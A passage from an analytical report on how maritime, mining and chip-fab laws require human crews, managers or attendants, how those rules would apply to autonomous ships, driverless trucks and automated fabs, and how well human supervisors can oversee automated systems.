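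A binding code would go in a new chapter of SOLAS. The collision regulations and STCW are separate treaties with their own amendment procedures, so the code wouldn't by itself change the lookout rule or end the requirement for an officer on the bridge.

### National laws and the ships that use them

Countries needn't wait for 2032 to allow ships without crews in their own waters. They have gone about it in different ways.

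| Country | Legal route | Ships in trials or service |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | A 2019 law on harbours and fairways lets the authorities permit autonomous sailing along the coast | *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre container ship, began service in 2022 and still had a small crew three years later; the 24-metre *Reach Remote* survey vessels carry nobody |
| Japan | Safety guidelines and case-by-case approval; the law on ships' officers still applies | Four ships and two remote centres, with crews on board |
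| South Korea | A law in force since January 2025 can exempt ships from crew rules during approved trials | Mostly large ships with navigation software and a normal crew |
| China | The 2021 maritime traffic law requires a qualified minimum crew; separate rules cover trials | *Zhi Fei*, a container ship that crews, remote operators or software can steer |
| United Kingdom | A 2023 code for workboats covers remotely operated vessels under 24 metres | Small survey craft with operators ashore |
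| United States | Statutes set minimum numbers of officers for larger ships | Small research and survey craft, many of them too small for those statutes |

Nearly all the vessels that routinely sail with no one on board are small. They map the seabed, inspect pipelines or measure the weather, and they carry no urgent cargo. Small vessels do less damage in a collision and are often below the size at which the manning rules start to apply. The large ships in the table show that software can navigate for long periods. In 2022 the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* sailed about 790 kilometres to Ise Bay and back, using its autonomous system for more than 97% of the time. The crew was on board throughout and handled the rest.

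People ashore still watch the uncrewed vessels. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes Norwegian craft that navigate by themselves and call for help from navigators on land, who can monitor several at once. Companies rarely publish how many people they have on each shift. The IMO mentions that Japan has two centres for four ships, which suggests that its trials aren't yet saving much labour, though a trial needs more staff than a commercial service would. One of the four ships is an island ferry, which falls outside the MASS Code because it carries passengers, so its approval depends on Japanese law.

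The American statutes are the most rigid. A ship of at least 1,000 gross tons that is subject to Coast Guard inspection must have a licensed master and three licensed mates, though two mates are enough on a voyage of less than 400 miles. Another section requires most merchant ships to divide their crews into at least three watches at sea. Congress wrote these numbers into law, so the Coast Guard can't remove them by adopting the MASS Code, whereas the NRC could replace its own rule requiring a fixed crew for reactors. Congress has made at least one exception, a pilot programme for uncrewed vessels that recover rockets at sea.

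British law is more flexible. It defines a master as anyone, other than a pilot, who has "command or charge of a ship", which doesn't obviously require the person to be aboard. The government sets most manning requirements in regulations and each ship's manning document, and can change both without a new Act.

### Choosing a flag

An owner who dislikes one country's crew rules can usually register the ship in another. The Law of the Sea Convention calls for a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but many registries accept a local company or agent as enough. Registries earn fees from each ship and compete for owners. A country's manning rules also apply to ships on its register when they are abroad. The Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Merchant Shipping (Manning and STCW) Regulations 2014* (2014), for example, apply to a Manx ship "wherever it may be".

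A single permissive registry could therefore weaken the rules across much of the world's fleet. It might approve a crew of 11 for a ship that another country would require to carry 13. Because SOLAS only requires "sufficient" manning, outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach. If the smaller crews caused no more accidents, other registries would have to allow them too or lose ships. Registries can also spread a strict rule, since one adopted by three governments could cover more than 40% of the world's tonnage.

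The MASS Code makes it harder for ships to switch flags. A ship's autonomy certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new government should issue another only when it is "fully satisfied" that the ship complies. A remote centre also needs a certificate for each ship from that ship's flag state, so a centre that controls ships under five flags deals with five governments. Any of the five can refuse to approve the shared plan for watches, which gives the strictest government some control over how the whole centre works.

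### What other countries can still refuse

A country can set conditions for entering its ports because they are part of its territory. Port inspectors already compare the people on board with the ship's manning document and can detain a ship that is short of qualified crew. If a Liberian-flagged ship arrived with its officer of the watch in an office in Oslo, Liberia might consider that lawful under the MASS Code. The port state could reply that the code is voluntary and that STCW, which is binding, requires an officer on the bridge.

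Registering a ship in a country that has joined none of the treaties wouldn't help its owner avoid their rules. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive 94/58/EC* (1994), since replaced, applied the principle that a foreign ship gets "no more favourable treatment" because of its flag. Port inspectors still use that principle.

The IMO urged governments to help autonomous ships operate safely, but only if the governments are satisfied that a ship complies with the code and with any extra safety measures in their waters. During the debate, one country restated its right to regulate the entry of such ships. Several others pointed out that many developing countries lack the experts to assess these ships. A port authority that can't assess a ship's software may turn the ship away.

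Countries have less power over ships that only pass along the coast. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through the territorial sea, and the coastal state can impose manning standards on them only when it is applying generally accepted international rules. Those rules are still written for ships with a crew. A binding MASS Code would probably become one of the accepted rules, and coastal states would then find it harder to object to autonomous ships, though they might do so on other grounds. Friedman points out that an autonomous ship's systems could gather information that threatens a coastal state's security, even unintentionally, and that the ship's passage might then not count as innocent.

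This helps explain why ships without crews have appeared first on short domestic routes. A Norwegian ship sailing between two Norwegian ports needs only Norway's approval. A Liberian-flagged ship sailing from Oslo to Rotterdam needs approval from Liberia, Norway and the Netherlands. For that voyage, *L*, the date when the law stops requiring a crew, is the day the last of the three agrees.

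## Mines: statutory managers, inspections and driverless trucks

The government where a mine is located sets its rules and sends the inspectors, and the owner can't move the mine to a more permissive country the way a shipowner can reflag a ship. Many mining rules followed explosions, fires and roof falls that killed dozens of people at once, so legislators focused on who manages a mine and who checks that it is safe to enter, and much less on who drives the trucks.

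Haul trucks in large open-pit mines can carry 200 tonnes or more and run mostly on private roads. Mining law usually requires companies to train their drivers but seldom requires a truck to have one. Mines could therefore introduce driverless trucks without any law being repealed. Codelco, Chile's state copper company, opened its Gabriela Mistral mine with them in 2008.

Some of the older wording fits driverless trucks badly. The US standards for surface metal mines forbid leaving mobile equipment "unattended" unless someone has put it in park and set the brake. The rule deals with parking, and American mines already run driverless trucks, but read literally it might cover a moving truck with an empty cab.

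### Who must be in charge

| Place | Whom the law requires | Kind of mandate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, underground coal | Foremen and examiners with certificates, usually from the state | Credential and presence |
| United States, surface metal | An examiner whom the company considers competent | Presence, where miners work |
| Western Australia | A site senior executive and other statutory managers | Responsible person and credential |
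| Queensland, coal | A site senior executive at or near the mine, and certified examiners or underground managers | Responsible person, credential and presence |
| South Africa | A manager for the daily running of the mine | Responsible person |
| British Columbia | A mine manager | Responsible person |
| China, coal | A mine head, and a leader underground on every shift | Responsible person and presence |

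The American rules for underground coal mines are in eCFR's *Mandatory Safety Standards—Underground Coal Mines* (1970, since amended many times). States normally certify foremen and examiners. If a state has no programme, the US Secretary of Labor can certify people who have at least two years' experience underground and have held the post for the past six months. Electricians also need a qualification, and one way to get it is to work for a year in a mine or a similar industry and then score at least 80% on each of five written tests.

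At a surface metal mine, the company decides who is competent to examine the workings. The federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) that this person should be able to recognise the hazards expected in that area. The rule does not require a state certificate.

In Queensland, the site senior executive, who holds the most senior post at a coal mine, must be at or near the mine, so a company can't run all its Queensland mines through one executive in Brisbane. Western Australia's 2022 mine safety regulations also require a site senior executive, along with other statutory posts, but neither state requires a driver in every truck.

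South Africa's law is unusual because it requires a machine to act when a human fails to. Since December 2022, diesel vehicles at mines must be able to slow down and stop automatically if the driver doesn't respond to a warning, wherever they pose a significant risk of collision. The manager remains responsible for the mine.

### Examining a mine with no miners in it

*Examination of working places* (eCFR, 2019) requires a surface metal mine to examine working places only if miners will go there. MSHA confirmed this when asked whether a company must examine idle areas, replying, "Only if miners have to perform work in these areas during the shift."

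The better reading is that a company owes no examination in a pit if no miner enters it during the shift. The examination has to happen before miners begin work, and MSHA describes working places as locations where miners work in extraction or milling. The definition still leaves some room for argument, because it covers any place in or about a mine "where work is being performed" without specifying that a human performs it, so a pit full of driverless trucks might qualify. If a mechanic goes in to recover a broken truck, an examination is required, but the mechanic could do it if the company has designated them as competent.

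Underground coal mines are different because some duties there depend on the machines. The table shows which posts federal law would still require at a hypothetical West Virginia coal mine if machines could do all the cutting and hauling. The mine has one longwall, a machine that shears coal from a face several hundred metres long, and belts that carry the coal to the surface.

| Post | Does federal law require it? | Does the duty continue if nobody else is underground? |
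|---|---|---|
| Preshift examiner | Yes, in the three hours before each eight-hour period | No |
| Foreman or other certified person who examines the working section | Yes, at least once a shift | No |
| Gas-alarm operator on the surface | Yes, if the mine uses an alarm system to meet certain rules | No |
| Belt examiner | Yes, each shift | Yes, while the mine produces coal and runs the belt |
| Methane tester | Yes, every 20 minutes at the longwall | Yes, while the equipment operates |
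| Electrician | Yes, for electrical work | Yes, when there is electrical work to do |
| Longwall operator | No | No such duty |
| Mechanic, mine planner or dispatcher | No | No such duty |

The preshift examination is required only when "any person is scheduled to work or travel underground". The company may also skip the weekly examination if nobody enters the mine for seven days. Taken alone, these rules would let a company stop examining a mine once it had removed the miners.

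But the methane tester and the belt examiner would still have to go underground. In a large mine one person could hardly do both jobs, because the tester has to take a reading every 20 minutes and the belts may run for miles. At 4.2 people per round-the-clock post, the two jobs need about nine staff. With people working underground again, the duties in the first three rows would also return.

It would also bring back other duties. US law requires mine rescue teams to be available whenever miners are underground, and a team usually has five members and an alternate, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations. The gas-alarm operator must be on the surface of the mine itself, which rules out a distant control centre. The alarm operator must also visit every working section at least once every six months, presumably to understand what the alarms refer to.

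A person may not need to test for methane so often. The longwall already has monitors that warn at 1% methane and cut the power at 2%. A person can measure in places that a fixed sensor misses, but more sensors might do that too. The same rules allow instruments instead of people elsewhere. Either a certified person or a monitoring system may test for methane in the air leaving a working section. A large underground air compressor may run with someone watching it continuously, or in a fireproof enclosure with sensors that can cut its power.

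MSHA could therefore allow sensors at the longwall without inventing a new kind of rule. A company can also petition to use a different method if it would protect miners at least as well. Until MSHA allows sensors or grants such a petition, producing coal with nobody underground would break federal law. A surface metal mine, by contrast, might run for a whole shift with nobody in the pit.

No federal rule requires the invented mine to have its longwall operator or mechanics, but most coal mines today could not produce for long without such workers, because machines jam, belts tear and roofs need support where the rock behaves unexpectedly.

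### Driverless trucks and the people around them

Mining companies had around 2,000 driverless haul trucks in service worldwide by mid-2024, and the number has grown since, especially in China. Counts differ partly because some include trucks that still carry a safety driver. In May 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng began using 100 electric driverless trucks at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Rio Tinto supervises much of the work at its iron ore mines in Western Australia from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

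Western Australia had no specific law on autonomous mining systems when they arrived. According to PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes*, this gap prompted the world's first code of practice for them. Mining companies and equipment makers drafted the code with the regulator, and the Department of Mines and Petroleum published it as *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015).

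The code is guidance, so a company may use another method if it is at least as safe. A court can still treat the code as evidence of what the company should have known. Under the code's main standard, which is performance-based, an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as one with drivers, even if it loses communications. If part of the system fails, the machines should shut down safely.

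Much of the code's detail concerns the people who still work on site. It advises companies to keep driverless machines away from people and ordinary vehicles, and to consider separate roads for light vehicles. Supervisors should understand how the system works. In an emergency, staff must be able to close off the area and stop the machines, and someone from the autonomous mining team may need to escort rescuers so they don't drive into the path of a truck.

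The code doesn't apply to remote operations centres or underground coal mines. It therefore sets no limit on how many trucks one controller in Perth may supervise, which falls under the company's general safety duties. Drilling for oil, gas and geothermal energy has a similar problem. In *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems*, Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues argue that safety rules require a "competent person" in control but don't define what control means when software adjusts the drill every 200 milliseconds.

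Western Australia changed its mine safety law in 2022, but its code of practice for autonomous mining remained in use. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2025), the regulator's page for the code, still refers to the 1994 Act that the code was written under. ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, on a government site for businesses, presents the code as a guide to complying with current safety law. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a code on mine traffic updated in August 2026, uses the same risk-based approach. Driverless haulage has spread under guidance like this without Parliament having to decide whether trucks can operate without a driver.

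A mine with driverless trucks still employs many people. At most such mines, someone operates the shovel that loads the trucks. Mechanics change tyres and repair engines, technicians calibrate the sensors and maintain the wireless network, and crews load explosives into drill holes. The water carts that keep down dust often have drivers. Explosives law separately requires trained or licensed people for blasting, so the law could still mandate people for that job after haul trucks no longer have drivers. Rescue also depends on people who can improvise in a place they may never have seen.

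### What the accidents show

In 2014 a driverless truck hit a water cart at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* reports that the cart's driver didn't know the truck was about to turn across the cart's path, and that the truck was going too fast to avoid the collision. The driver had only minor injuries. The state regulator investigated and also criticised how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system.

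Nobody was in the truck, but the accident happened because a person was still working near it. Two human drivers might have seen each other slow down or talked by radio, but the driver of the cart had to know what the software would make the truck do. This is why the code strongly emphasizes separating people from the trucks. The accident also suggests that a partly automated mine may have dangers that neither an ordinary mine nor one with no people in it has.

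It is hard to judge the safety of driverless trucks from general accident figures. In 2023 MSHA reported 40 deaths in US mines so far that year, ten of them in "powered haulage", a category that covers much more than trucks. A death at the Morenci copper mine in July 2026 was the 16th that year and the fourth in powered haulage, according to MSHA (2026). China's mining deaths fell by 6.1% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China reports fewer coal mining accidents, fatalities in 2025* (2025), but that figure covers the whole industry, and better ventilation or the closure of dangerous mines could explain the fall as well as automation could.

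Rio Tinto said in 2017 that its driverless trucks had caused no injuries since it introduced them in 2008. This is encouraging, but the company has an interest in reporting a good safety record, and the claim covers only its own fleet. The first mines to buy these trucks were also large and modern, so they may already have been safer than average.

Driverless trucks can produce safety evidence much faster than autonomous ships. Suppose trucks with drivers have one fatal accident per 2,000 truck-years. By the calculation used earlier for ships, showing with 95% confidence that driverless trucks do no worse would take about 6,000 truck-years without a fatal accident. A world fleet of 2,000 trucks would need three years, compared with 75 years for the four ships in Japan's trials. Regulators would have to collect hours and accident figures for driverless trucks separately and compare them with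 figures from similar mines that still use drivers.

### China: fewer miners, more responsible managers

China's State Administration of Work Safety's *煤矿领导带班下井及安全监督检查规定* (2010, amended 2015) requires every shift at an underground coal mine to have a mine leader who goes down and comes up with the workers. Mine leaders include the head of the mine, the rest of the leadership team and the deputy chief engineers. The head must take at least five of these shifts a month. Open-pit coal mines use the same rules as a reference.

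A mine that runs three shifts a day has about 90 shifts to cover each month. If it has ten leaders and the head does only the minimum, the other nine must each cover more than nine shifts. The mine posts the name of the leader on shift at the entrance, and the outgoing leader hands over to the next one underground. If no leader goes down, the workers have the right to refuse to go down, and the mine is not allowed to cut their pay for refusing.

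The leader must look for hazards, stop dangerous work and order everyone out when necessary. A manager who shares the workers' danger has a strong reason to give that order in time. If a mine has an accident with no leader underground, the fine is 500,000 to 20 million yuan, and the mine's head loses 30% to 80% of the previous year's income.

The government also sets a maximum number of workers who may be underground. The current limits are in the 2023 *煤矿单班入井（坑）作业人数限员规定*. One of their stated aims is to push mines towards automation. They also reduce the number of people who could be killed in an explosion.

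| Place in the mine | Most people per shift, severe hazards | Most people per shift, other mines |
|---|---|---|
| Whole underground mine producing at least 5 million tonnes a year | 850 | 450 |
| Mechanised coal face, production shift | 25 | 20 |
| Mechanised coal face, maintenance shift | 40 | 30 |

The ceilings allow more people at a mechanised coal face for maintenance than for production. This suggests that maintenance is among the hardest jobs to automate, since machines already do most of the cutting but people repair them. The figures in the table are the same as in a trial version, *煤矿井下单班作业人数限员规定（试行）* (2018), so a mine that already meets its ceiling can wait before it automates further. The later rules do, however, extend the policy to open-pit coal mines.

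Officials do enforce these limits on the number of people underground. In a case published by Shaanxi's Department of Emergency Management, inspectors reviewing video found that a mine had exceeded the limit at a tunnel heading by more than 20% during a night shift in September 2025. They ordered the mine to stop production and fined it and the people responsible. Under the 2018 limit of 18 people for a mechanised heading in a mine with severe hazards, 22 people would have exceeded the limit by more than 20%.

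Another Shaanxi case shows why a mine can't yet rely on instruments alone. While staff were adjusting the ventilation and moving sensors, the system recorded no gas data for almost six hours. The rules required people to take readings by hand during the gap, but nobody did. A camera had also drifted out of position, leaving part of the area unwatched.

In October 2025, officials in Xinjiang, a large coal region, issued a draft notice (*关于进一步加强煤矿智能化建设和推进智能化煤矿常态化运行的通知*) calling for robots to replace people more quickly in dangerous and heavy jobs. But the notice says that key systems in "intelligent" mines are still immature and work poorly together, and it warns companies against building showpieces to pass inspections. A mine can therefore count as intelligent in official statistics while people still do much of its work.

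China revised its main technical rules for coal mines in 2025. Guo (2025), in *新版《煤矿安全规程》将于明年施行 立规明矩强化矿山安全治理*, counts 56 new articles and 353 with substantive changes. The revised rules took effect on 1 February 2026. The government is also revising the Mine Safety Law, which has had no substantive revision since it took effect in 1993. The draft, *中华人民共和国矿山安全法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026), encourages mines to use automation to reduce the number of workers and their hours.

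The draft does not reduce the number of managers. Each coal or other solid-mineral mine would need a mine head, a chief engineer and deputy heads for safety, production and machinery, none of whom could also work for another mining company. Leaders would still have to go underground. Sxcoal's *China's safety regulator issues guidelines to strengthen work safety* (2026) describes separate guidelines, from September 2026, that make the leaders of state-owned coal companies more accountable. New permit rules will raise the requirements for mine managers from January 2027, according to Sxcoal's *Changes in China new coal mine safety permit rules* (2026).

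It is unclear whether a leader would have to go down a mine with no workers. The 2010 rule requires a leader on every shift, which suggests so, but it also requires the leader to go down and come up with the workers, which makes little sense if there are none. Sending a leader down alone would endanger that person without protecting anyone else, so regulators would have good reason to apply the duty only when workers are underground. They haven't had to decide, because mines still need maintenance crews.

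Other duties in the draft law are easier to classify. An offshore oil company must keep a standby boat near any platform with people on it, so the duty ends when the crew leaves. A mine must keep a watch at its tailings dam, which holds back ore-processing waste, and staff must monitor the dam by hand as well as with sensors. That duty also protects the people who live downstream, so it would continue even if no miners remained.

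## Chip fabs: chemical and fire rules instead of operator licences

Mining law specifies who must be in charge of a mine, but chip factories, or fabs, have no equivalent rule. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China and the chip-making countries of the European Union do not license anyone to run a chip production line, set a minimum crew for one, or require anyone to stand beside the machines.

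Chip line operators probably don't need licences because a badly run line mostly hurts its owner. A mistake usually spoils wafers, the silicon discs on which companies build chips, while one in a mine or on a ship can kill people. The danger to workers and neighbours comes from the chemicals, and the law requires people to look after those.

### How a fab runs

Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps over two or three months. Machines coat it with thin films, print patterns on it with light, etch material away and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry the wafers between machines in sealed boxes of up to 25. Dispatching software decides which box goes where next. Each machine takes the wafers out, follows a stored recipe and sends them on, often to another machine that measures the result.

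A manager at SK hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, told The Elec that the company's main fabs were at level 3 to 4 on a scale where level 5 is full autonomy. At that level, many processes run without an operator constantly watching them.

People handle most faults and repairs. When a part wears out, technicians stop the machine, replace the part, clean the chamber and run test wafers before production resumes. Engineers trace defects to the step that caused them, which is hard when a fault shows up weeks later. Suppliers send specialists for the most complicated machines, and a separate crew looks after the fab's water, gases, exhaust and waste.

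### Fire and toxic gas in the United States

Fabs use silane, which can ignite on contact with air, and arsine, which is deadly at very low concentrations. The International Fire Code, a model code that US states and cities adopt and amend, covers such materials in a chapter on fabs. It requires an emergency control station, on the premises but outside the fabrication area, that receives alarms from the sprinklers, gas detectors and emergency power system.

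A person must staff the emergency control station at all hours. New York City's code has the same requirement: "Trained personnel shall continuously staff the emergency control station." Ohio, where Intel is building fabs, adopted an amended version of the model chapter in Ohio Administrative Code's *Semiconductor fabrication facilities* (2025). Many of its changes are to references to other codes. States can also change the requirements themselves. In Virginia Administrative Code's *IFC Chapter 27 Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities*, the state rewrote the clause on which signals the station must receive.

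This is a presence rule with an implied minimum of one person, who needs training but no licence. Unlike the duty to examine a surface metal mine, this one doesn't lapse when workers leave, because it depends on the hazardous materials in the building. A fab with an empty production floor would still need someone at the station, and a control centre in another city wouldn't count as "on the premises".

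Gas detectors must close the supply valve automatically, so the attendant is not the main defence against a leak. The attendant works out what the alarms mean, calls for help and can tell firefighters where the dangerous gas is. The code also requires an on-site emergency response team that holds regular drills, but it does not set the team's size.

Chip companies help write these rules. The US Semiconductor Industry Association's *FABS overview and accomplishments* (2021) lists code changes that the association proposed and won, including new requirements for emergency planning and alarm testing, and the removal of storage separation rules that applied only to the chip industry. Staffing one post around the clock costs a fab just over four salaries, so the industry has little reason to try to remove the rule that requires it.

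OSHA's process safety standard applies to a fab only if it keeps enough of a listed chemical on site, such as 100 pounds of arsine. The company must then train the people who operate the process and assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". That wording implies that there are operators, but the standard sets no number and requires no licence. It exempts unoccupied remote sites, such as the Alaskan chlorine plant, but this exemption would rarely apply to a fab in an industrial suburb. A separate Environmental Protection Agency rule requires companies with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to make a qualified person or position responsible for managing the risk.

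### Boilers and wastewater

Operator licences apply mainly to the supporting plant, and they vary by state. Ohio licenses the operators of larger steam boilers, but Arizona has no state licence for them. Massachusetts, which has several smaller fabs, licenses both boiler operators and the people who treat industrial wastewater. Fabs produce a lot of wastewater, some of it containing hydrofluoric acid, which the company must neutralise before the water enters a public sewer.

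These rules depend on which equipment a fab uses, so one that heats its buildings with waste heat from its own cooling system may not need a boiler operator. Where a state lets licensed operators be on call, one person may also cover several systems.

### Asia and Europe

Governments in Asia require more named specialists, but they too regulate the chemicals and leave the production line alone.

| Place | Whom the law requires | What triggers the duty |
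|---|---|---|
| Japan | A qualified supervisor for seven especially dangerous gases, including silane and arsine; certified safety staff on each shift at large plants that produce high-pressure gas | Using any amount of the seven gases; producing gas above a set volume |
| Taiwan | Trained supervisors for work with hazardous chemicals, solvents and high-pressure gas; certified specialists for toxic chemicals and wastewater | For chemical and solvent supervisors, employees doing the work; for the specialists, the substances themselves |
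| South Korea | A hazardous chemical manager, who must attend or send a trained person when workers load or unload the chemicals | Handling the chemicals as a business |
| China | Certified staff in the fire control room at all hours, normally at least two; licensed operators for boilers | Having the control room or the boiler |
| European Union | A named person or post in charge of the response to a major accident | Keeping at least a set amount, such as one tonne of arsine |

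Taiwan's rules on chemical and solvent work apply when an employer has workers do the job, so using robots to change the chemical drums would remove the need for the supervisors they require. The Japanese and South Korean duties would mostly remain, because they depend on what the fab stores or uses. China's fire control room rule is the strictest example, since it requires a minimum number of credentialed staff in a fixed place.

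Radiation law comes closest to regulating who handles a production machine. Some inspection machines use X-rays, and South Korea requires companies that have them to appoint a radiation safety manager. In 2024, two workers at Samsung's Giheung site received excessive doses while servicing an X-ray machine, after a safety interlock failed to cut the beam. Driverless trucks similarly endanger workers who have to approach them.

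### What the companies have promised

SK hynix has the clearest target, an "autonomous fab" by 2030. Doh Seung-yong, who leads the company's digital transformation, announced it in March 2026. According to The Korea Times (2026), Doh's reason was that chip production can't grow as fast as demand from AI. New fabs take a long time to build, so the company also wants more output from the ones it has.

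That reason partly answers Lee's question, in the debate with Cotra, about whether people are the bottleneck in a fab. Lee suggested that replacing them might save wages without making the machines run faster, though both agreed that building more fabs would be profitable. If software finds faults sooner, machines spend less time idle, which is worth far more than a technician's salary. According to early figures from Doh, reported in Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026), AI had cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than 50%, and the company expected robots to reduce its stock of parts by about 30%. But Doh described the software as helping engineers decide, which is still far from replacing them.

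Samsung wants all its factories, including those that make phones and appliances, to be "AI-driven" by 2030. YoungSoo Lee, a Samsung executive, wants AI that "independently executes optimal decisions" (Samsung, 2026). The company also plans to use robots to monitor places that are dangerous for people, but none of these plans commits it to a fab with nobody in it.

In a press report, *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, Saleem (2026) describes a system for sharing live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, as a route to fully unmanned fabs by 2030. A supplier could diagnose a broken machine from its own office instead of sending a technician. This would reduce the number of people on site, but a person would still do some of the work remotely.

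Saleem thinks Samsung also wants to weaken its union, which had just won a bonus worth 10.5% of annual operating profit, provided profits are high enough. The bonus gives Samsung little reason to cut jobs, because the total, as Saleem describes it, depends on profit, and a smaller workforce would divide the same amount. Automation would mainly help Samsung by making a strike less damaging.

*Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the three rival memory makers were working on a common charging standard for mobile robots in fabs. This is a useful step towards unmanned production, but it also suggests that the work is still at an early stage, with little more than three years left before 2030.

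TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Intel appear to have set no date for a fab without people. TSMC has a digital twin, or virtual copy of a fab, called FabTwin, according to Teleinfotoday (2026). Engineers use digital twins to test layouts and schedules without interrupting production. SK hynix also has one, and Buntz (2026) reports in *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* that it will enter commercial use in stages.

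### How many people Samsung needed during a strike

A labour dispute in May 2026 produced a rare estimate of the minimum number of people a chip company needs. Samsung's unions had announced an 18-day strike. South Korean law requires safety systems to keep running during a strike, along with work that prevents equipment damage or product spoilage. On 18 May a court in Suwon ordered the unions not to disrupt either kind of work, with a penalty of 100 million won (about $70,000) a day.

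Samsung then told the unions that it needed 7,087 people a day, 2,396 for safety and 4,691 to protect equipment and products (Financial News, *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed*, 2026). The company's chip division has roughly 78,000 employees (Kim, *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling*, 2026), so Samsung was asking for about 9% of them.

Samsung had an interest in a high number, since nobody on the list could strike. The unions argued that weekend staffing would be enough. The court required the usual staffing level for "weekdays or weekends/holidays", which each side read in its own favour. The Financial News (2026) reports that the court set no exact number. Samsung's figure also covers the research centre and some staff outside the chip division, so it doesn't show how many people a single production line needs.

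Samsung's preparations are better evidence than its estimate that its fabs need people, because they were costly and would have been unnecessary if the fabs could run without staff. Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside* reports that the company began removing about 360,000 wafers from the automated transport system at its Pyeongtaek site, apparently in case the system stopped with the wafers inside. Samsung also fed fewer new wafers into some lines. The Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026) explains that a staff shortage at one step can lower quality as well as output, because each wafer passes through hundreds of steps in sequence.

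Unlike an operator mandate, the court order restricts strikers and bases their duty on whatever staffing Samsung normally uses. If Samsung automated half of those jobs, normal staffing would fall, and so would the number of people who had to work through a strike.

### A fab in Phoenix

The law requires only a small share of the workers at a fab like TSMC's first in Phoenix, Arizona. That fab employed about 3,000 people in 2025, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). Phoenix now uses the 2024 edition of the model fire code, with the local changes in Phoenix Fire Department's *Phoenix Fire Code / 2024 IFC Adopted Amendment Packet* (2026).

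The table assumes that Phoenix keeps the model code's rule on staffing the control station. The other numbers are deliberately high, because the fire code sets no size for the response team and the fab may not need a certified wastewater operator. As before, a post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people.

| Job | Assumed staffing | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency control station | One person at all hours | 4.2 |
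| Emergency response team | Four people at all hours | 16.8 |
| Wastewater treatment | One person at all hours | 4.2 |
| Manager for chemical risks | One person in office hours | 1 |
| Running and repairing the production machines | Nobody | 0 |
| **Total** | | **26.2** |

The legally required crew is about 26 people, or less than 1% of the workforce. At $200,000 each, they would cost $5.2 million a year, at a site where TSMC plans to invest $265 billion. The comparison is rough, because the 3,000 employees include office staff and probably people preparing for later fabs, and may not include contractors and suppliers' technicians. But even if Phoenix needed only 9% of its workforce, the share Samsung asked for during the strike, it would need 270 people, about ten times the legally required crew.

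TSMC also expected to employ more people in Arizona. *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona*, published by In Business Phoenix, gives a plan for 6,000 employees by the end of the decade, about when SK hynix and Samsung hope to have their autonomous factories. More fabs will be open by then, so the number of employees per fab could still fall.

Nearly all the people in a fab are therefore there because the work needs them, not because the law requires them. Technicians have to repair machines, and engineers have to find the causes of defects, partly with the unwritten knowledge that Lee described. Cotra's remark that the AI industry is lightly regulated fits the production floor much better than a mine or a reactor. A company can automate the floor without any change in the law, so the legal delay there is zero, whatever the date *M* when the machines are ready.

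The control station is different, because the law would still require someone there even if the fab no longer had any technicians. The model code allows a local fire official to approve an alternative that is at least as safe, though it isn't clear that this covers replacing a person with software. The question will matter to a chip company only when its machines can repair one another, because until then the fab will have people in it all night anyway.

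## Whether the required human can control an automated system

A fab's attendant has to interpret alarms and call for help. Reactor operators, grid operators and ships' masters have a harder job, because they must notice when an automated system is going wrong and take over from it. An operator mandate limits what AI may do only if they can do this. Otherwise, the software still makes the decisions, and the mandate only adds a few salaries to the company's costs.

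### How a supervisor loses control

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who want to get rid of the operator automate whatever they can and leave them the rest, which often includes emergencies. She also explained why people who mostly watch a machine are badly prepared for emergencies.

Experiments published in 1950 showed that even highly motivated people can't reliably notice changes on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but somebody still has to notice if the alarms fail, and nobody noticed when they failed in Ohio in 2003. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge objected that people can copy figures into a log without taking them in.

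Skill fades more slowly. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. But an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice when a fault calls for more than ordinary skill. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of people supervising automated plants would lack the experience of the first, who had learned by running plants by hand.

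Understanding a plant takes time as well. Operators who controlled a process by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they reach their limit.

Even a supervisor who notices something odd may not act on it. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and one is wrong. The operator would spot a wrong one 90% of the time, but also mistakenly doubts 2% of the good ones. When the operator has a doubt, the chance that the AI system is wrong is only

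$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 4\%$$

Roughly 20 of the 21 or so recommendations that the operator doubts turn out to be fine. An operator with that record will learn to ignore their own doubts, and a manager who sees 20 needless interruptions for every useful one will probably encourage this. Deferring to the machine is then reasonable, but an operator who does so will miss the one serious error.

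### What the experiments found

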